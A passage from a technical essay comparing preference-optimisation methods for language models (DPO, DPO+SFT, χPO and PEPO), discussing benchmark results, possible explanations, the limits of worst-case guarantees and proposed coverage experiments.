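| MBPP Plus | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The SFT term helped most on tests where DPO had little or no effect. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the 4.6-point difference is a little over twice its standard error, which makes it stronger evidence than the GPT-4 comparisons. A second seed could still give a different result, since the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

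*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also provides some outside support. In an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, DPO improved the model, and adding the SFT loss improved it further.

### Why DPO+SFT can help without its guarantee

The counterexample to DPO+SFT shows only that the method can fail on some problem when the reward class isn't convex, so these results don't contradict it. The method might work well on ordinary data for several reasons.

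One possibility is that the pessimism argument holds approximately. A network may be able to represent rewards close to the averages that matter, even though its class isn't convex. None of these experiments tests this, but one could train a model to reproduce the average of two fine-tuned models' implicit rewards and measure the remaining error.

Another is that the SFT term keeps the preferred responses likely. Liu and colleagues did measure this, and found that the log-probability of the preferred responses stayed notably higher with DPO+SFT than with DPO. They attribute the drop under DPO to overoptimisation. However, the SFT term directly rewards high probability for these responses, so it would have this effect whether or not the theory explains the better scores.

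The simplest explanation may be imitation. UltraFeedback contains responses from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the ones that Liu and colleagues trained. Copying the preferred responses could improve a 7-billion-parameter model even if the DPO loss did nothing, and would be a natural way for it to get better at mathematics. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, or doing that first and then running plain DPO, would help test this, but Liu and colleagues report neither. Using π_ref's own responses as the baseline would also help, since the model would then have no better responses than its own to imitate.

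Tuning may also have contributed to the difference. Liu and colleagues selected the weight of the SFT term on held-out data but took β and the other settings from a public recipe for DPO. They did not report whether DPO would perform as well if β were better tuned. Their argument about gradients suggests that it would not, but a few more runs would settle the question.

### PEPO and the current use of DPO

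Barla and colleagues developed another pessimistic method, PEPO, and report that it consistently improved on DPO in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the model on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the resulting policies assigns to it, after correcting for each policy's average implicit reward, so a response needs support from every policy to be likely.

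PEPO implements pessimism differently, and it needs neither a convex policy class nor the probabilities of the model that generated the data. In the one-prompt counterexample, suppose one policy has learned the true reward and the other has learned the rival reward. Each gives a₀ a probability of 0.063 and puts nearly everything else on a different rare response. PEPO takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each response and then normalises. The smaller probability is tiny for both rare responses, so PEPO gives a₀ about 99% of the time. It samples by drawing responses from one of the policies and rejecting most of them, and here it would accept about one in sixteen. The method works only if the policies make different mistakes, and they may share some because they all start from the same model.

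PEPO's guarantee covers only the tabular setting, in which there are finitely many prompts and responses and the policy can be any distribution. In experiments, PEPO also improved on DPO for a model with 34 billion parameters. This result supports using pessimism in practice, but it isn't evidence for the χ² penalty or the SFT term, which PEPO doesn't use.

Theoretical work on χPO has continued. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends it to labels that someone has corrupted or randomised for privacy.

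Plain DPO is used widely enough to be the usual baseline. The released Zephyr models were trained with DPO, and Liu and colleagues based their experiments on the Zephyr recipes. The instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM2, a family of small open models, were also trained with DPO, according to *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025). *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that practitioners typically use DPO on models that have already had some alignment training, with clean, high-quality data. It names sensitivity to noisy labels as the main obstacle to replacing PPO with DPO in large-scale training.

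Clean data and a good starting model also leave a pessimistic method the least to add. If π_ref already gives good answers fairly often, and training stops after one or two passes, DPO may never reach the region where χPO did much better. *ConfPO* describes most DPO variants as adding little to DPO, with SimPO as the exception. SimPO evidently scores well on chat benchmarks, although the guarantees for χPO and DPO+SFT do not apply to it because it has no reference policy and so no density ratio in its loss.

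### What a test can show about a worst-case guarantee

A single-policy guarantee covers every problem that meets its assumptions, and each experiment tests only one problem, so good results on TL;DR can't confirm the guarantee. Bad results could refute it only if the assumptions held and the regret exceeded the bound, and neither is realistic for neural networks. With 93,000 comparisons, χPO's bound is so loose that any win rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with the theorem.

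The experiments depart from the theorems in other ways. χPO's theorem assumes that π_ref wrote the responses, but the TL;DR comparisons date from 2020, three years before Pythia, so no Pythia model could have written the responses. The theorem bounds how far the policy's expected reward falls below a comparator policy's when responses are sampled at random. In the experiments, the model always chose the most likely next token, and GPT-4o judged whether its summaries beat a fixed set of summaries.

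Experiments can, however, test the mechanism behind the theory, which predicts that regret depends on how well the data cover the comparator and not on how well they cover everything else. None of the language-model experiments above deliberately varied coverage. A suitable test could use a large reward model as the source of truth, as Gao and colleagues did, so that every policy's true value is measurable. The comparator could be best-of-N sampling with that reward. Researchers could then fine-tune π_ref so that it almost never gives some kinds of response that the comparator doesn't need, and train χPO, DPO+SFT and DPO on fresh comparisons from the fine-tuned model.

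If the theory holds in practice, χPO's regret should barely change as those responses become rarer, while DPO's should grow. DPO+SFT should behave like χPO if the network class is close enough to convex, and more like DPO otherwise. If DPO's regret didn't grow, poor coverage of other policies would be unlikely to explain its decline on TL;DR, and the shape of its loss would be a more likely cause.
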